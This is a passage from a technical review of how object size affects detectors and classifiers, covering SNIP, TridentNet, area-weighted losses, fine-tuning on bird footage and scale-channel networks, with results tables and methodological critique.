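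Sizes also vary widely within COCO. The relative length is about 0.024 for the smallest tenth of objects and 0.472, almost 20 times as much, for the largest tenth. In a 640 × 480 pixel photograph, these values correspond to squares about 13 and 262 pixels wide. Singh, Najibi and colleagues (2021) report in *Scale Normalized Image Pyramids with AutoFocus for Object Detection* that small objects make up 40 per cent of the objects in COCO's validation images but only 0.3 per cent of the area.

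### Shrinking and enlarging ImageNet

The first experiment tested image classification, which doesn't require locating objects. Singh and Davis shrank ImageNet's images to between 48 and 128 pixels a side, enlarged them to 224 by interpolation, and gave them to a network trained on sharp 224-pixel images. The network's accuracy fell as the intermediate images got smaller.

Lost detail alone could explain that result, so they compared this network with two others on images of 48 and 96 pixels.

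| Network | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Sharp, 224 pixels | Small images enlarged to 224 |
| Built for small images | Small images at their own size | Small images at their own size |
| Fine-tuned | Sharp, 224 pixels, then small images enlarged to 224 | Small images enlarged to 224 |

The network built for small images had a modified first layer. For 48-pixel images, the layer moved its filters one pixel at a time instead of two, so that it discarded less of the picture. This network did much better than the standard one, but the fine-tuned network did better still.

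An image enlarged from 48 pixels contains no more information than the original, so all three networks had the same information about each object. Fine-tuning still corrected some of the standard network's errors, so some of them must have come from the difference between its training images and the test images, not from lost detail. Lost detail does limit how accurate any network can be on such images, but the standard network's accuracy was well below that limit.

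After enlargement, the test objects covered as many pixels as the objects in the standard network's training images, but they were blurrier. The experiment therefore gives less support than the paper suggests to its conclusion that convolutional networks are not robust to changes in scale. The fine-tuned network's lead over the network built for small images is also hard to interpret, because the fine-tuned network had trained on sharp images first and so had more training in total. Enlarging an image also spreads each object over more cells of the feature maps, which helps the network preserve whatever detail is left.

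Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019), in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, changed the pixel size itself. They trained a classifier on ImageNet at 224 pixels and tested it at other resolutions without further training:

| Test resolution (pixels) | 64 | 128 | 224 | 288 | 384 | 448 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 29.4 | 65.4 | 77.0 | 78.4 | 77.7 | 76.6 |

Accuracy peaked at a test resolution above the training resolution. Touvron and colleagues attribute this to the usual way of preparing training images, which is to cut out a random part of each photograph and enlarge it. As a result, an object appears on average 0.8 times as large in testing as in training. Enlarging the test images by 1/0.8, to 280 pixels, should cancel the difference, and accuracy was highest at 288.

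Larger test images can also contain more real detail, so the peak alone does not prove that matching sizes matters. Tests at 224 pixels give stronger evidence. Training at 160 pixels worked better there than training at 224, even though the test images had the same detail and the 160-pixel training images had less. The steep fall at 64 and 128 pixels is harder to interpret, because shrinking images both removes detail and makes the objects an unfamiliar size.

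### Five training schemes on COCO

Singh and Davis then tested detection with Deformable R-FCN, a two-stage detector, and gave every version the same proposals. Differences between the scores therefore come from the second stage, where Miller and colleagues found most losses.

COCO's photographs are typically 480 pixels on the shorter side. For the test, Singh and Davis enlarged them to 1,400 pixels on that side, which makes a 20-pixel-wide object about 58 pixels wide. They measured AP only on objects that were small in the original photograph.

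| Training images (shorter side) | Training objects | AP, small objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 pixels | Only those up to 80 pixels in the original | 16.4 |
| 800 pixels | All | 19.6 |
| 1,400 pixels | All | 19.9 |
| Mixed: 480, 800 and 1,400 pixels | All | 19.5 |
| Mixed, with SNIP | All, but each only at suitable resolutions | 21.4 |

Training at the test resolution gained only 0.3 points over training at 800 pixels, less than expected. Singh and Davis attribute this to the larger objects. An object 300 pixels wide in the original image becomes 875 pixels wide when the image is enlarged, too big for the network to classify correctly, and they argue that training on such objects makes the detector worse.

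If so, leaving out the larger objects should have raised the score, but it fell to 16.4. Singh and Davis explain that objects over 80 pixels make up about 30 per cent of the total, and that without them the training data have too little variation in appearance and pose. Mixing resolutions keeps all the objects, but it also trains the detector on tiny versions of small objects and huge versions of large ones. It scored no better than training at 800 pixels.

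### Which objects count at which resolution

SNIP (Scale Normalization for Image Pyramids) keeps every object in training while avoiding extreme sizes. An image pyramid is a set of copies of one image at different resolutions. The detector trains on all the copies, but an object counts toward training only in those where its size is close to 224 pixels, the size of the backbone's original training images. The last column of the table gives the resulting sizes for a 640 × 480 pixel photograph.

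| Shorter side of the copy | Objects that count (original size) | Size in the copy |
|---|---|---|
| 480 pixels | Over 120 pixels | Over 120 pixels |
| 800 pixels | 40 to 160 pixels | 67 to 267 pixels |
| 1,400 pixels | Up to 80 pixels | Up to 233 pixels |

A 20-pixel cup counts only in the largest copy of the image, and a 300-pixel dog counts only in the smallest. A 60-pixel bottle counts in two copies because neighbouring size ranges overlap by 40 pixels.

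The training procedure ignores objects outside the size range, because treating them as background would teach the detector to reject them. It also ignores proposals outside the range and, when training the proposal network, anchors that overlap an excluded object by more than 0.3. In testing, the detector processes all three copies, discards detections outside each copy's size range and merges the rest.

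The later paper by Singh, Najibi and colleagues restates the principle in terms of the feature map, where an object should cover between 5 and 15 cells in each direction. At the stride of 16 used here, that means 80 to 240 pixels. The smallest objects still fall short of this range even in the largest copy, where the 20-pixel cup covers fewer than four cells.

Singh and Davis also compared the training schemes across all object sizes:

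| Training | Testing | All | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 pixels | 800 pixels | 34.5 | 16.3 | 37.2 | 47.6 |
| 800 pixels | Three resolutions | 35.9 | 19.5 | 37.3 | 48.5 |
| Three resolutions | Three resolutions | 35.6 | 19.5 | 37.5 | 47.3 |
| SNIP | Three resolutions | 37.8 | 21.4 | 40.4 | 50.1 |

In the first two rows, with the same training, adding enlarged copies at test time raised AP on small objects by 3.2 points. Enlarging a 480-pixel photograph adds no detail, so the photographs already contained information about small objects that the detector failed to use at 800 pixels. This result is better explained by coarse feature maps discarding detail inside the network than by a lack of detail in the photographs.

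SNIP added a further 1.9 points on small objects, 3.1 on medium ones and 1.6 on large ones. The gap between small and large objects narrowed only from 29.0 points to 28.7. The sizes of the training objects clearly affect accuracy, but controlling them this way explains little of that gap.

SNIP also improved proposals. With the original anchors and images at 800 pixels, only 58 per cent of labelled objects had an anchor that overlapped them by at least 0.5. After Singh and Davis improved the proposal network in other ways, SNIP raised the share of objects with a fitting proposal from 68.1 to 74.4 per cent for objects under 25 pixels, but only from 96.7 to 98.0 per cent for objects of 50 to 100 pixels.

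### Whether lost examples explain the drop

Singh and Davis did not directly test their explanation for the score of 16.4. A useful control would be to remove 30 per cent of the objects at random, regardless of size, and measure how far AP fell.

The comparison with SNIP offers some evidence that larger objects help a detector recognize small ones when the larger ones are shrunk to a manageable size. In the copies at 1,400 pixels, SNIP trains on the same objects, those up to 80 pixels, as the detector that scored 16.4. It also trains the same filters on larger objects at lower resolutions, and its AP on small objects is 5.0 points higher. However, to save time, Singh and Davis switched SNIP on only after three of the seven epochs. The detector had already trained without the size limits, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the extra objects.

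The number of lost examples probably does not explain the whole drop. *Simple Copy-Paste is a Strong Data Augmentation Method for Instance Segmentation* (Ghiasi, Cui and colleagues, 2020) provides a rough estimate of its effect. It tested pasting objects from one training image into another. A detector trained with pasting on 75 per cent of COCO was about as accurate as one trained on all of COCO without it. Pasting added 1.5 AP points on the full dataset, so losing a quarter of the images must have lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points as well. Singh and Davis's detector lost 3.5 points when they removed 30 per cent of the objects at 1,400 pixels. The two detectors differ considerably, and the estimate covers objects of all sizes, but the comparison suggests that the kind of object removed mattered as well as the number.

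The average of 30 per cent also hides differences between classes. Some classes, such as beds and trains, usually look large in photographs, so removing objects over 80 pixels takes away most of their training examples. The detector then has little chance of recognizing the few small ones in the test, and COCO's AP gives these classes the same weight as any other.

*Scale-Aware Trident Networks for Object Detection*, by Li, Chen and colleagues (2019), makes a more controlled comparison. Their detector, TridentNet, has three parallel branches that space out their filters differently, so each draws on a different-sized area of the image. Li and colleagues trained some versions in which every branch learned from all objects, and others in which each branch learned only from objects in its own size range. They also varied whether the branches shared their filters.

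| Filters | Objects for each branch | AP, small | AP, large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | All | 20.6 | 55.1 |
| Separate | Own size range | 21.4 | 54.2 |
| Shared | All | 21.8 | 56.7 |
| Shared | Own size range | 23.0 | 55.9 |

With separate filters, limiting the object sizes each branch trained on helped with small objects but hurt with large ones. Li and colleagues suspect that each branch had too few examples and overfitted. Sharing filters, which lets every branch benefit from all the examples, raised the score by 1.6 points on small objects and 1.7 on large ones. But it raised the scores almost as much when there was no size limit, by 1.2 and 1.6 points, so losing examples seems to have done little harm in this design. One reason may be that the early layers of the backbone, which all branches use, still learned from objects of every size.

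### What replaced SNIP

SNIP was slow because the detector had to process three copies of every image. Its direct successor, *SNIPER* (Singh, Najibi and Davis, 2018), applies nearly the same size rule to crops of 512 × 512 pixels instead of whole images. It trained three times as fast and was about as accurate, with an AP of 43.5 compared with 43.6 for SNIP on the same backbone. In the largest copies, at three times the original size, a crop covers only about 171 × 171 pixels of the original photograph. Training on these crops worked about as well as training on much larger ones, so the detector evidently did not need to learn from the whole scene.

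TridentNet built the idea into the network, so it needed only one copy of the image in testing. With comparable training, it reached an AP of 46.8, slightly above SNIPER's 46.1. Li and colleagues also tested a faster version that makes a single pass over the image, using only the middle branch after training. This version did worse with the size rule, scoring 37.8 when each branch had trained on its own size range and 40.0 when all branches had trained on all objects.

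Most detectors now rely on feature pyramids and random resizing of the training images. Ghiasi and colleagues resized images to between 0.1 and 2 times their original size, instead of the usual 0.8 to 1.25, and overall AP rose significantly. This seems to contradict the poor result for mixed resolutions on COCO, but Ghiasi and colleagues trained for much longer. Singh and Davis trained for seven epochs and found no improvement at eight or nine. In the experiments by Ghiasi and colleagues, accuracy kept rising until 96 epochs with the narrow range, and until 576 with the wide range and pasted objects. A network can apparently learn to handle widely varying sizes if it trains for long enough, which weakens the case for excluding objects.

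Detectors are still sensitive to input resolution even when they have feature pyramids. RetinaNet, which has one, drops from 37.8 to 31.9 AP when the shorter side of the input shrinks from 800 to 400 pixels, according to figures cited by Singh, Najibi and colleagues. RF-DETR, a much newer detector, also lost accuracy when Robinson and colleagues reduced its input resolution, most of all on small objects.

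### Higher resolution in recent detectors

The benefit of enlarging images for small objects has held up better than SNIP's rule. In *Shortcut Learning in a Public Grape Disease Dataset*, Wang (2026) trained and tested YOLO11n, a small, fast detector, on images of diseased grapevines at 640 and 960 pixels. Wang repeated the training five times at each resolution with different random seeds, so an effect of resolution can be distinguished from chance. The scores below use the same 0 to 100 scale as before.

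| | 640 pixels | 960 pixels | Difference | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP, all objects | 50.8 | 50.6 | −0.2 | 0.731 |
| Small | 16.6 | 18.0 | +1.4 | 0.018 |
| Medium | 36.6 | 41.8 | +5.2 | 0.075 |
| Large | 58.7 | 58.1 | −0.6 | 0.367 |

The dataset's images were originally 640 pixels wide and high, so enlarging them to 960 added no detail. The gain on small objects therefore supports the earlier finding on COCO that detectors can use the same information better when it covers more pixels. Overall AP did not show this gain, so anyone who looked only at that score would conclude that resolution made no difference.

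The evidence is not especially strong. Wang compared five scores (the fifth was AP at an IoU of 0.5), so a standard correction would require a *p* below 0.01. Wang replies that AP on small objects was the main measure from the start. The gain is also modest, and small objects still score 40 points lower than large ones. The first seed alone would have given a gain twice as big, 2.9 points, which is a reason for caution about the many studies that train each detector once.

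*Optimizing YOLO27, YOLO26, YOLO11, and YOLOv8 for Fine-Grained Small-Object Detection and Segmentation* (Sapkota and Karkee, 2026) tests YOLO26 on apple orchards. The detectors had to find young green apples and two of their parts, the stalk and the calyx (the remains of the flower). Raising the resolution from 640 to 960 pixels increased AP by about 5 points in the two smallest versions of YOLO26, but by less than 2 in the three larger ones. In the largest version, the share of objects found at the chosen threshold fell from 76.5 to 63.1 per cent. Differences of a point or two mean little, because each version was trained only once and there were only about 50 test images. Sapkota and Karkee do not report AP by object size.

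Higher resolution has a second advantage when the original photographs are large, because shrinking them to fit the detector discards detail. Mbobda-Kuate and Kasmi (2026), in *When Bigger is Worse*, trained YOLO11 to find solar panels on roofs in Madagascar, partly in drone images up to 5,280 pixels wide. They measured accuracy relative to model size, and by that measure raising the input from 416 to 1,280 pixels with 897 training images gained as much as using all 8,977 images at 416 pixels. *TargetFinder* (2026), a study of detecting buttons and other controls on computer screens, found that higher resolution clearly improved the detection of small controls, while extra training on images full of them barely helped. This suggests that a shortage of small controls in the training data was not the main problem.

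Engineers can preserve the detail of a large photograph by cutting it into overlapping tiles and running the detector on each one. In a test on images of drones, *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) compared tiling with shrinking the whole image to 640 × 640. With tiling, the detector missed 43.4 per cent of extra-small drones instead of 73.5 per cent, and AP for them at an IoU of 0.5 rose from 13.3 to 31.2. But false alarms increased, and AP for large drones fell from 85.5 to 66.1 because tile boundaries cut them into pieces. SNIP's testing method avoids much of this problem because it takes detections of large objects only from the smallest copy of the image, where the objects are still whole.

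## Detectors trained with some object sizes missing or reweighted

To test how the object sizes in training affect a detector, researchers leave out the labels for some sizes, give some sizes more weight in training, or add images that contain the missing sizes. This is a more direct test than resizing whole images, which changes how large the objects look to the detector but keeps the same labelled objects.

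### Training without small objects

Hosoya and colleagues wanted to know whether a detector could learn to find small objects without labels for them, since small objects take a lot of effort to label. They trained Faster R-CNN and FCOS on COCO with labels only for medium and large objects.

On test images at their original size, the detectors had less than half the AP on small objects that they had when trained on all the labels. Hosoya and colleagues then ran each detector on every test image and on a copy enlarged about two times. They took the detections of medium and large objects from the original and those of small objects from the copy. A cup 20 pixels wide is about 40 pixels wide in the copy, a size the detector was trained on.

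Enlarged objects are blurrier than the ones in the training images. Hosoya and colleagues prepared the detectors for this by shrinking some training images to a third of their size and enlarging them again. These blurred copies made up about 41 per cent of the training images. The table gives AP on small objects for this method and two others.

| Labels used in training | Test images | Faster R-CNN | FCOS |
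|---|---|---|---|
| All sizes | Original | 11.9 | 22.3 |
| Medium and large | Original | 5.2 | 7.7 |
| Medium and large, with blurred copies | Enlarged 2 to 2.2 times | 13.7 | 23.6 |
| Medium and large, with half-size copies | Original | 7.3 | 14.5 |
| Medium and large, plus machine-made labels for small objects | Original | 11.0 | 22.4 |

Enlarging the test images more than made up for the missing labels, but the fully labelled detectors were never tested on enlarged images and would probably have improved too, as Singh and Davis's detector did. Hosoya and colleagues also used the same images to choose the best enlargement and to score the detectors. The result shows that higher resolution can offset a lack of small examples, but it doesn't show that the lack is harmless.

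The detectors still tended to miss very small objects, such as distant people. Doubling may not enlarge these objects enough, since a 12-pixel object is only 24 pixels wide in the enlarged copy, smaller than almost any object the detectors were trained on.

The last row of the table avoids the uneven comparison because its detector needs only one pass over the original image. Hosoya and colleagues ran the two-pass detector on COCO's training images and used its confident detections of small objects, along with some shrunken examples, to train this new detector. It came close to the fully labelled one, so people may not need to label small objects, although the new detector did learn from real small objects with machine-made labels. The results also depend heavily on the confidence threshold for those labels. FCOS reached 22.4 with a threshold of 0.7, but only 13.6 with 0.3 and 15.2 with 0.9.

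### Why shrunken training images fell short

Hosoya and colleagues also tried the reverse, adding copies of the training images at a half, a third or a quarter of their size. A 50-pixel cup becomes a 25-pixel cup in a half-size copy, so the detector gets small examples without extra labeling. Half-size copies worked best, but they recovered only about a third of the lost accuracy for Faster R-CNN and just under half for FCOS.

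Hosoya and colleagues attribute this to differences in context and perspective. For instance, real small objects are more likely to appear in crowds, and shrinking a photograph of one large object doesn't create a crowd. Enlarging the test images doesn't remove these differences, but the benefit of higher resolution may hide their effect.

The unlabelled small objects are another possible explanation. Hosoya and colleagues do not say whether training ignored these objects or treated them as background. If it treated them as background, the detector learned to reject real small cups in the original images but to accept shrunken cups in the half-size copies. Enlarging the test images would avoid much of this conflict, because the cups would no longer be the size the detector had learned to reject.

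In *Dynamic Scale Training for Object Detection*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) report a result that fits this second explanation. They trained Faster R-CNN entirely on collages of four photographs, each shrunk to half its width and height, and kept the labels for objects of every size. AP on small objects was 21.9, compared with 21.1 after ordinary training, but AP on large objects fell from 48.1 to 36.8. Objects 16 to 32 pixels wide in the collages were 32 to 64 pixels wide in the original photographs. Over that range, shrunken medium objects worked about as well as real small ones as training examples, even though a collage is an unnatural context.

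### Giving large objects more weight

Ben Saad, Facciolo and Davy (2023) made training concentrate on large objects in *On the Importance of Large Objects in CNN Based Object Detection Algorithms*, and accuracy rose on small objects as well as large ones. The more obvious way to improve a detector that is bad at small objects is to concentrate on those instead.

Training adjusts a detector to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its boxes, classes and confidence scores are. Normally every object in a batch of training images has the same weight in this number. Ben Saad and colleagues instead weight object *i*, with height *h*ᵢ and width *w*ᵢ, by the logarithm of its area:

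*W*ᵢ = log(*h*ᵢ × *w*ᵢ)

They divide each weight by the sum of all the weights in the batch, so that the loss for the batch is

*L* = Σᵢ (*W*ᵢ / Σₖ *W*ₖ) × *L*ᵢ,

where *L*ᵢ is the loss for object *i* alone. Suppose a batch contains one object of 20 × 20 pixels and one of 200 × 200. Their weights are 6.0 and 10.6, so the small object gets 36 per cent of the total weight and the large one 64 per cent.

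The shift in weight toward large objects has to be mild. Weighting by area itself would give the small object only 1 per cent of the weight. It cut the overall AP of YOLO v5 from 37.2 to 21.7, and weighting by the square root of the area cut it to 24.3. Weighting by the logarithm of the area raised it to 39.8. The table shows AP on COCO without and with the logarithmic weights for four detectors, including InternImage-T, a convolutional network.

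| Detector | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN | 22.3 → 24.8 | 48.5 → 51.8 | 51.3 → 56.0 |
| YOLO v5 | 29.7 → 31.5 | 52.0 → 54.9 | 61.7 → 65.4 |
| DETR | 31.2 → 33.1 | 53.1 → 52.9 | 62.8 → 65.9 |
| InternImage-T | 30.9 → 33.2 | 53.8 → 55.6 | 67.4 → 71.4 |

InternImage-T gained about 2 points on small and medium objects and about 4 on large ones. All four detectors improved more on large objects than on small ones, so the gap between the two widened. On nuScenes, a dataset of driving scenes, InternImage-T gained 1.1 points on small objects and 2.7 on large ones, but lost 0.3 on medium ones.

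Ben Saad and colleagues believe that by training on large objects, the backbone learns features that are useful at every size. To test this, they trained YOLO v5 on objects of only some sizes, froze its backbone and trained the remaining layers on all objects.

| Sizes used to train the backbone | Further training | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | None | 18.7 | 32.5 | 48.2 |
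| Small and medium | None | 26.5 | 45.1 | 40.1 |
| Large | All sizes, backbone frozen | 27.1 | 48.7 | 54.2 |
| Small and medium | All sizes, backbone frozen | 25.3 | 42.4 | 44.6 |

The backbone trained on large objects gave better results at every size, including small, although by their count only 27 per cent of COCO's training objects are large. They also measured how much large and small objects changed the network's parameters. The two had about equal influence without the weights, but with them large objects had up to 16 times as much influence on the first block of the backbone early in training, and about 4 times as much later. This block produces simple features such as edges, which may be clearer on large objects.

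A second explanation is that small objects are less useful for training because slight labelling errors matter more for small boxes than for large ones. *Robust Tiny Object Detection in Aerial Images amidst Label Noise* (2024) tested this sensitivity by adding errors to the labels of an aerial dataset. Box errors at a noise level of 30 per cent cut accuracy by nearly half, whereas missing labels at a level of 60 per cent lowered it by less than 2 points. Giving small objects less weight might help by limiting the damage from bad boxes. If so, the benefit should shrink when annotators draw the boxes more carefully, but Ben Saad and colleagues did not test this.

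Some of their figures are also inconsistent. They state that the weights raise the share of large objects in COCO from 29 to 54 per cent. If typical small, medium and large objects are 20, 60 and 200 pixels wide, the formula gives only about 37 per cent with areas in pixels. Their tables also give different scores for YOLO v5 on medium and large objects. The improvement across four detectors is more convincing than these figures.

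*Scale-Aware Relay and Scale-Adaptive Loss for Tiny Object Detection in Aerial Images* (2025) weights objects in the opposite direction, increasing the loss for badly placed boxes on smaller objects, on the grounds that larger objects otherwise receive higher penalties. The best weighting may well depend on the dataset, since aerial images contain few large objects to learn from.

### Fine-tuning on birds

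Engineers usually deal with unfamiliar sizes by fine-tuning, which means training a detector further on images from its intended use. *Towards benchmarking Western Bluebird detection in the wild* (Arriaga Santana, Rosas Scull and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors with and without fine-tuning, using images from fixed cameras that filmed nest boxes in a Mexican national park at 3,840 × 2,160 pixels. The median bird covers roughly 160 × 160 pixels, which is large by COCO's limits, but it fills only about 0.3 per cent of the frame. If the frame is shrunk to a width of 640 pixels for the detector, the same bird is only about 27 pixels wide.

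To study errors, Arriaga Santana and colleagues labelled 529 birds in 505 extra frames from four new recording sessions. The smaller-size group in the table contains 350 birds about 90 to 180 pixels wide in the original frame, and the larger-size group contains 179 birds about 180 to 360 pixels wide. They also divided the birds into four equal groups by size and measured recall at a confidence threshold of 0.25.

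| Model | Fine-tuned | AP, smaller birds | AP, larger birds | Recall, smallest quarter | Recall, best quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO-World | No | 11.5 | 20.5 | 17.4% | 50.8% |
| YOLO-World | Yes | 52.1 | 53.3 | 78.3% | 99.4% |
| RT-DETR | Yes | 44.0 | 43.1 | 83.5% | 98.7% |
| SAM 3 | No | 73.4 | 71.6 | 85.2% | 96.0% |

The researchers prompted YOLO-World, an open-vocabulary detector, with phrases such as "a flying bird". Before fine-tuning, it scored almost twice as high on the larger birds as on the smaller ones, but afterwards it scored about the same on both.

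Fine-tuning nearly removed the effect of size on AP, but the recall figures show that much of the effect remained. The smallest quarter of the birds made up more than half of those the fine-tuned YOLO-World missed. AP shows less of this partly because the smaller group is so broad that it mixes the hardest birds with easier ones. AP also depends on how a detector ranks its boxes, so a bird can count towards it even if its box scores below 0.25. A fine-tuned Mask R-CNN, however, had its lowest recall, 93.2 per cent, on the largest quarter.

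Fine-tuning also changes much more than the sizes a detector has seen. From the 4,435 training images, YOLO-World could also learn this species, the nest boxes, the forest background and the way the annotators draw bounding boxes. Fine-tuning also changed its confidence scores, and the share of birds it found in the main test video rose from 0.8 to 89.7 per cent. Before fine-tuning, its AP at an IoU of 0.5 was already 45.4, so it had evidently placed boxes on many of the birds but scored them too low to count. To isolate the effect of size, an experimenter could fine-tune the detector only on the larger birds and check whether it still missed the smaller ones.

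SAM 3, a model from Meta that outlines every object matching a text prompt, had little size gap in AP without fine-tuning, so training on these birds is not always necessary to get similar scores at both sizes. But on the main test video, AP for its outlines was only 22.3 and most of its detections were false alarms, so its results on the four extra sessions may not carry over to other recordings.

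### Rare sizes or too little variety

Small objects are common in COCO, but they are concentrated in fewer photographs than medium or large ones. Chen and colleagues found that about 52 per cent of the images contain a small object, compared with 71 per cent for medium objects and 83 per cent for large ones. A detector may therefore be trained on plenty of small objects but too few different scenes containing them.

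Chen and colleagues compared two remedies. The first increased the loss on small objects until it equalled the loss on medium and large ones, which gives the existing examples more influence without adding new ones. The second used collages whenever small objects had contributed 10 per cent or less of the loss in the previous step.

| Training | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21.1 | 39.9 | 48.1 |
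| More weight on small objects | 21.4 | 39.3 | 47.4 |
| Collages when needed | 24.4 | 41.9 | 49.3 |

New small examples helped about ten times as much as extra weight on the old ones. After six times the usual number of training steps, the ordinary detector's score on small objects had fallen to 19.8, while the score of the detector trained with collages had risen to 26.1. Chen and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting, in which a network learns its training examples too specifically to do well on new ones. Collages also change the objects' surroundings and the number of objects per image, so variety in size is not the only possible reason for the gain.

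Pretraining can help more when it matches the whole spread of object sizes in the target data than when it matches only the average. In *Scale Match for Tiny Person Detection*, Yu, Gong and colleagues (2019) trained detectors on COCO before training them on photographs of distant people at the seaside, who average 18 pixels in size. With COCO unchanged, AP at an IoU of 0.5 was 43.4 for people of up to 20 pixels. Shrinking all of COCO's images so that the average object size matched gave 43.0. Resizing each image by a different amount, so that the whole spread of sizes matched, gave 46.8, or 47.3 when the resizing also preserved the order of object sizes. The benefit was under one point on a second dataset, made from shrunken street scenes.

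The number of labels still matters. According to *Generalized Small Object Detection* (2026), detectors trained with 10 per cent of the labels reach 69.2 per cent of their full score on small objects, compared with 78.1 per cent on objects in general. But removing labels reduces the variety of examples as well as their number.

Results for individual classes suggest that the variety of training examples matters. In the examples that Hosoya and colleagues show, the detector trained without small objects found some small fire hydrants and skateboards that the detector trained on all labels missed. Both classes have many larger examples to learn from. The detector trained without small objects did worse on traffic lights and remote controls, which are mostly small in COCO and so lost most of their examples.

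On balance, failures are more closely linked to a lack of varied examples than to the rarity of a size. Leaving a size out of the labels entirely does cause many failures at the original resolution, but once a detector has some examples of that size, adding new ones helps far more than giving more weight to the existing ones. None of these experiments tests the effect of variety directly by changing only the variety of small examples while keeping their number fixed.

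## Networks trained at one size and tested at others

The experiments with missing and reweighted sizes changed the training data but not the network's structure. According to the structural explanation, a better-designed network could learn an object at one size and recognize it at others. Researchers test this by training networks on objects of a single size and measuring how accuracy changes as the test objects shrink or grow. Most of these experiments use image classifiers instead of detectors.

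### Invariance and covariance

Jansson and Lindeberg (2021), in *Scale-invariant scale-channel networks*, distinguish two ways in which a network can handle resizing correctly. Let *f* be an image, *S*ₜ*f* the same image resized by a factor of *t*, and *Λ* the function that turns an image into features or class scores. The network is scale covariant if

*Λ*(*S*ₜ*f*) = *S′*ₜ(*Λf*)

for every image and every *t*. Here *S′*ₜ is a change to the features that depends on *t* but not on the image, so resizing the image changes the features in a predictable way. (Many papers call this property equivariance.) The network is scale invariant if

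*Λ*(*S*ₜ*f*) = *Λ*(*f*),

so that resizing changes nothing at all. A detector needs both properties. If a dog in the picture becomes twice as wide and high, its class should stay the same, but its box should double in width and height.

A convolutional layer is covariant to shifts but not to resizing. It slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image and adds up the weighted pixels at each position. Suppose a filter with the weights −1, 2, −1 slides along a row of dark pixels (0) crossed by a bright line (1). If the line is one pixel wide, the filter's response on it is 2, wherever the line lies. If the line is two pixels wide, the response is 1 on each of its pixels, whereas a layer covariant to resizing would give 2 on both. A filter twice as wide, with weights half as large, would restore the response of 2, but an ordinary network has to learn that filter separately. *Just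 a Matter of Scale?* (Altstidl, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example, with a filter that detects a small plus sign but not the same sign at twice the size.

The number of layers and their strides matter too, because they determine how much of the image each cell of the last feature map depends on. With 3 × 3 filters and a stride of 2 in every second layer, a cell depends on 13 × 13 pixels after four layers and 61 × 61 after eight. A cell in the four-layer network therefore cannot cover a whole 50-pixel object. A cell in the eight-layer network can, but its cells are 16 pixels apart, so a 10-pixel object may fall within a single one. An ordinary network therefore works best at a particular object size, which depends on its fixed filters, depth and strides.

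### Handwritten digits at unfamiliar sizes

Jansson and Lindeberg (2020), in *Exploring the ability of CNNs to generalise to previously unseen scales*, measured how well networks trained on digits of one size recognise digits of other sizes. They took handwritten digits from MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 pixel images, resized them to between half and eight times their original size, and centred them in images of 112 × 112 pixels. They trained each network on 50,000 digits at a single size (1, 2 or 4 times the original) and tested it on 10,000 digits at each of 17 sizes. Above size 4, parts of a digit may extend beyond the image, so only sizes from ½ to 4 times the original, an eightfold range, give a fair test.

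An ordinary network with eight convolutional layers, trained on digits at size 2, recognized 99.4 per cent of digits at that size, but only 53.6 per cent of digits half as large and 40.9 per cent of digits twice as large. The same kind of network trained at size 4 recognized 13.6 per cent of digits at size 1, little better than the 10 per cent or so expected from guessing.

Lost detail cannot explain these failures. A network trained at size 1 recognized 99.3 per cent of the same size-1 digits, so they contained enough detail to be recognized, and enlarging a digit removes no detail. Context cannot explain the failures either, because the background is blank.

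The effects of structure and training sizes are harder to separate. Training data can make up for the missing structure, but only at the sizes they contain. When Jansson and Lindeberg trained the ordinary network on digits of all sizes from 1 to 4, its accuracy was above 98 per cent throughout that range but only 67.3 per cent at size ½. The 2021 paper also reports that training on a range of sizes, such as 1 to 2, did not improve accuracy outside that range. Learning that a digit is the same at sizes 1 and 2 did not help the network recognize it at size 4.

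### How scale channels work

A scale-channel network handles different sizes through its structure, by applying a small base network with the same weights to several resized copies of the image. The main experiments use 17 copies, each about 1.19 times as large as the one before. Each copy and its pass through the base network form a scale channel, which produces a score for each class. The network then takes either the maximum or the average of each class's scores across the channels.

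The proof of invariance is short. If *φ* is the base network, channel *s* computes *φ*(*S*ₛ*f*). For an image resized by *t*, the same channel computes

*φ*(*S*ₛ*S*ₜ*f*) = *φ*(*S*ₛₜ*f*),

which is what channel *st* computed for the original image. Resizing therefore moves the scores along the list of channels without changing them, and neither the maximum nor the average depends on their order.

An invented example with five channels shows the shift. The numbers are the scores for "7" when the image contains a 7.

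| Size of the copy | ¼ | ½ | 1 | 2 | 4 | Maximum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original digit | 0.1 | 0.6 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 4.0 | 1.06 |
| Digit twice as large | 0.6 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 4.0 | 1.06 |

The larger digit gets its highest score in the half-size copy, where it is the size the base network was trained on. The proof assumes infinitely many channels, but a real network has only a few, so a high score could shift past the last channel and be lost. Jansson and Lindeberg reduce this risk by adding channels beyond the sizes needed for training and by training the base network from scratch, so that it tends to learn to give low scores to digits that are much too large or too small.

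Applying one filter to rescaled copies of an image is mathematically equivalent to applying rescaled copies of the filter to the original image. Some designs therefore keep the image at one size and apply each filter at several sizes.

### Why the way of combining channels matters

Jansson and Lindeberg compared four scale-channel designs with the ordinary network. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the networks trained at size 2.

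| Design | ½ | 1 | 1.4 | 2 | 2.8 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 14.4 | 53.6 | 95.5 | 99.4 | 90.3 | 40.9 | 16.7 |
| Channels joined in a fully connected layer | 9.5 | 46.7 | 94.8 | 99.4 | 89.4 | 39.8 | 13.1 |
| Sliding windows, maximum | 91.9 | 98.8 | 98.7 | 98.9 | 98.5 | 93.1 | 41.5 |
| Foveated, maximum | 98.8 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 75.9 |
| Foveated, average | 98.6 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 99.3 | 88.5 |

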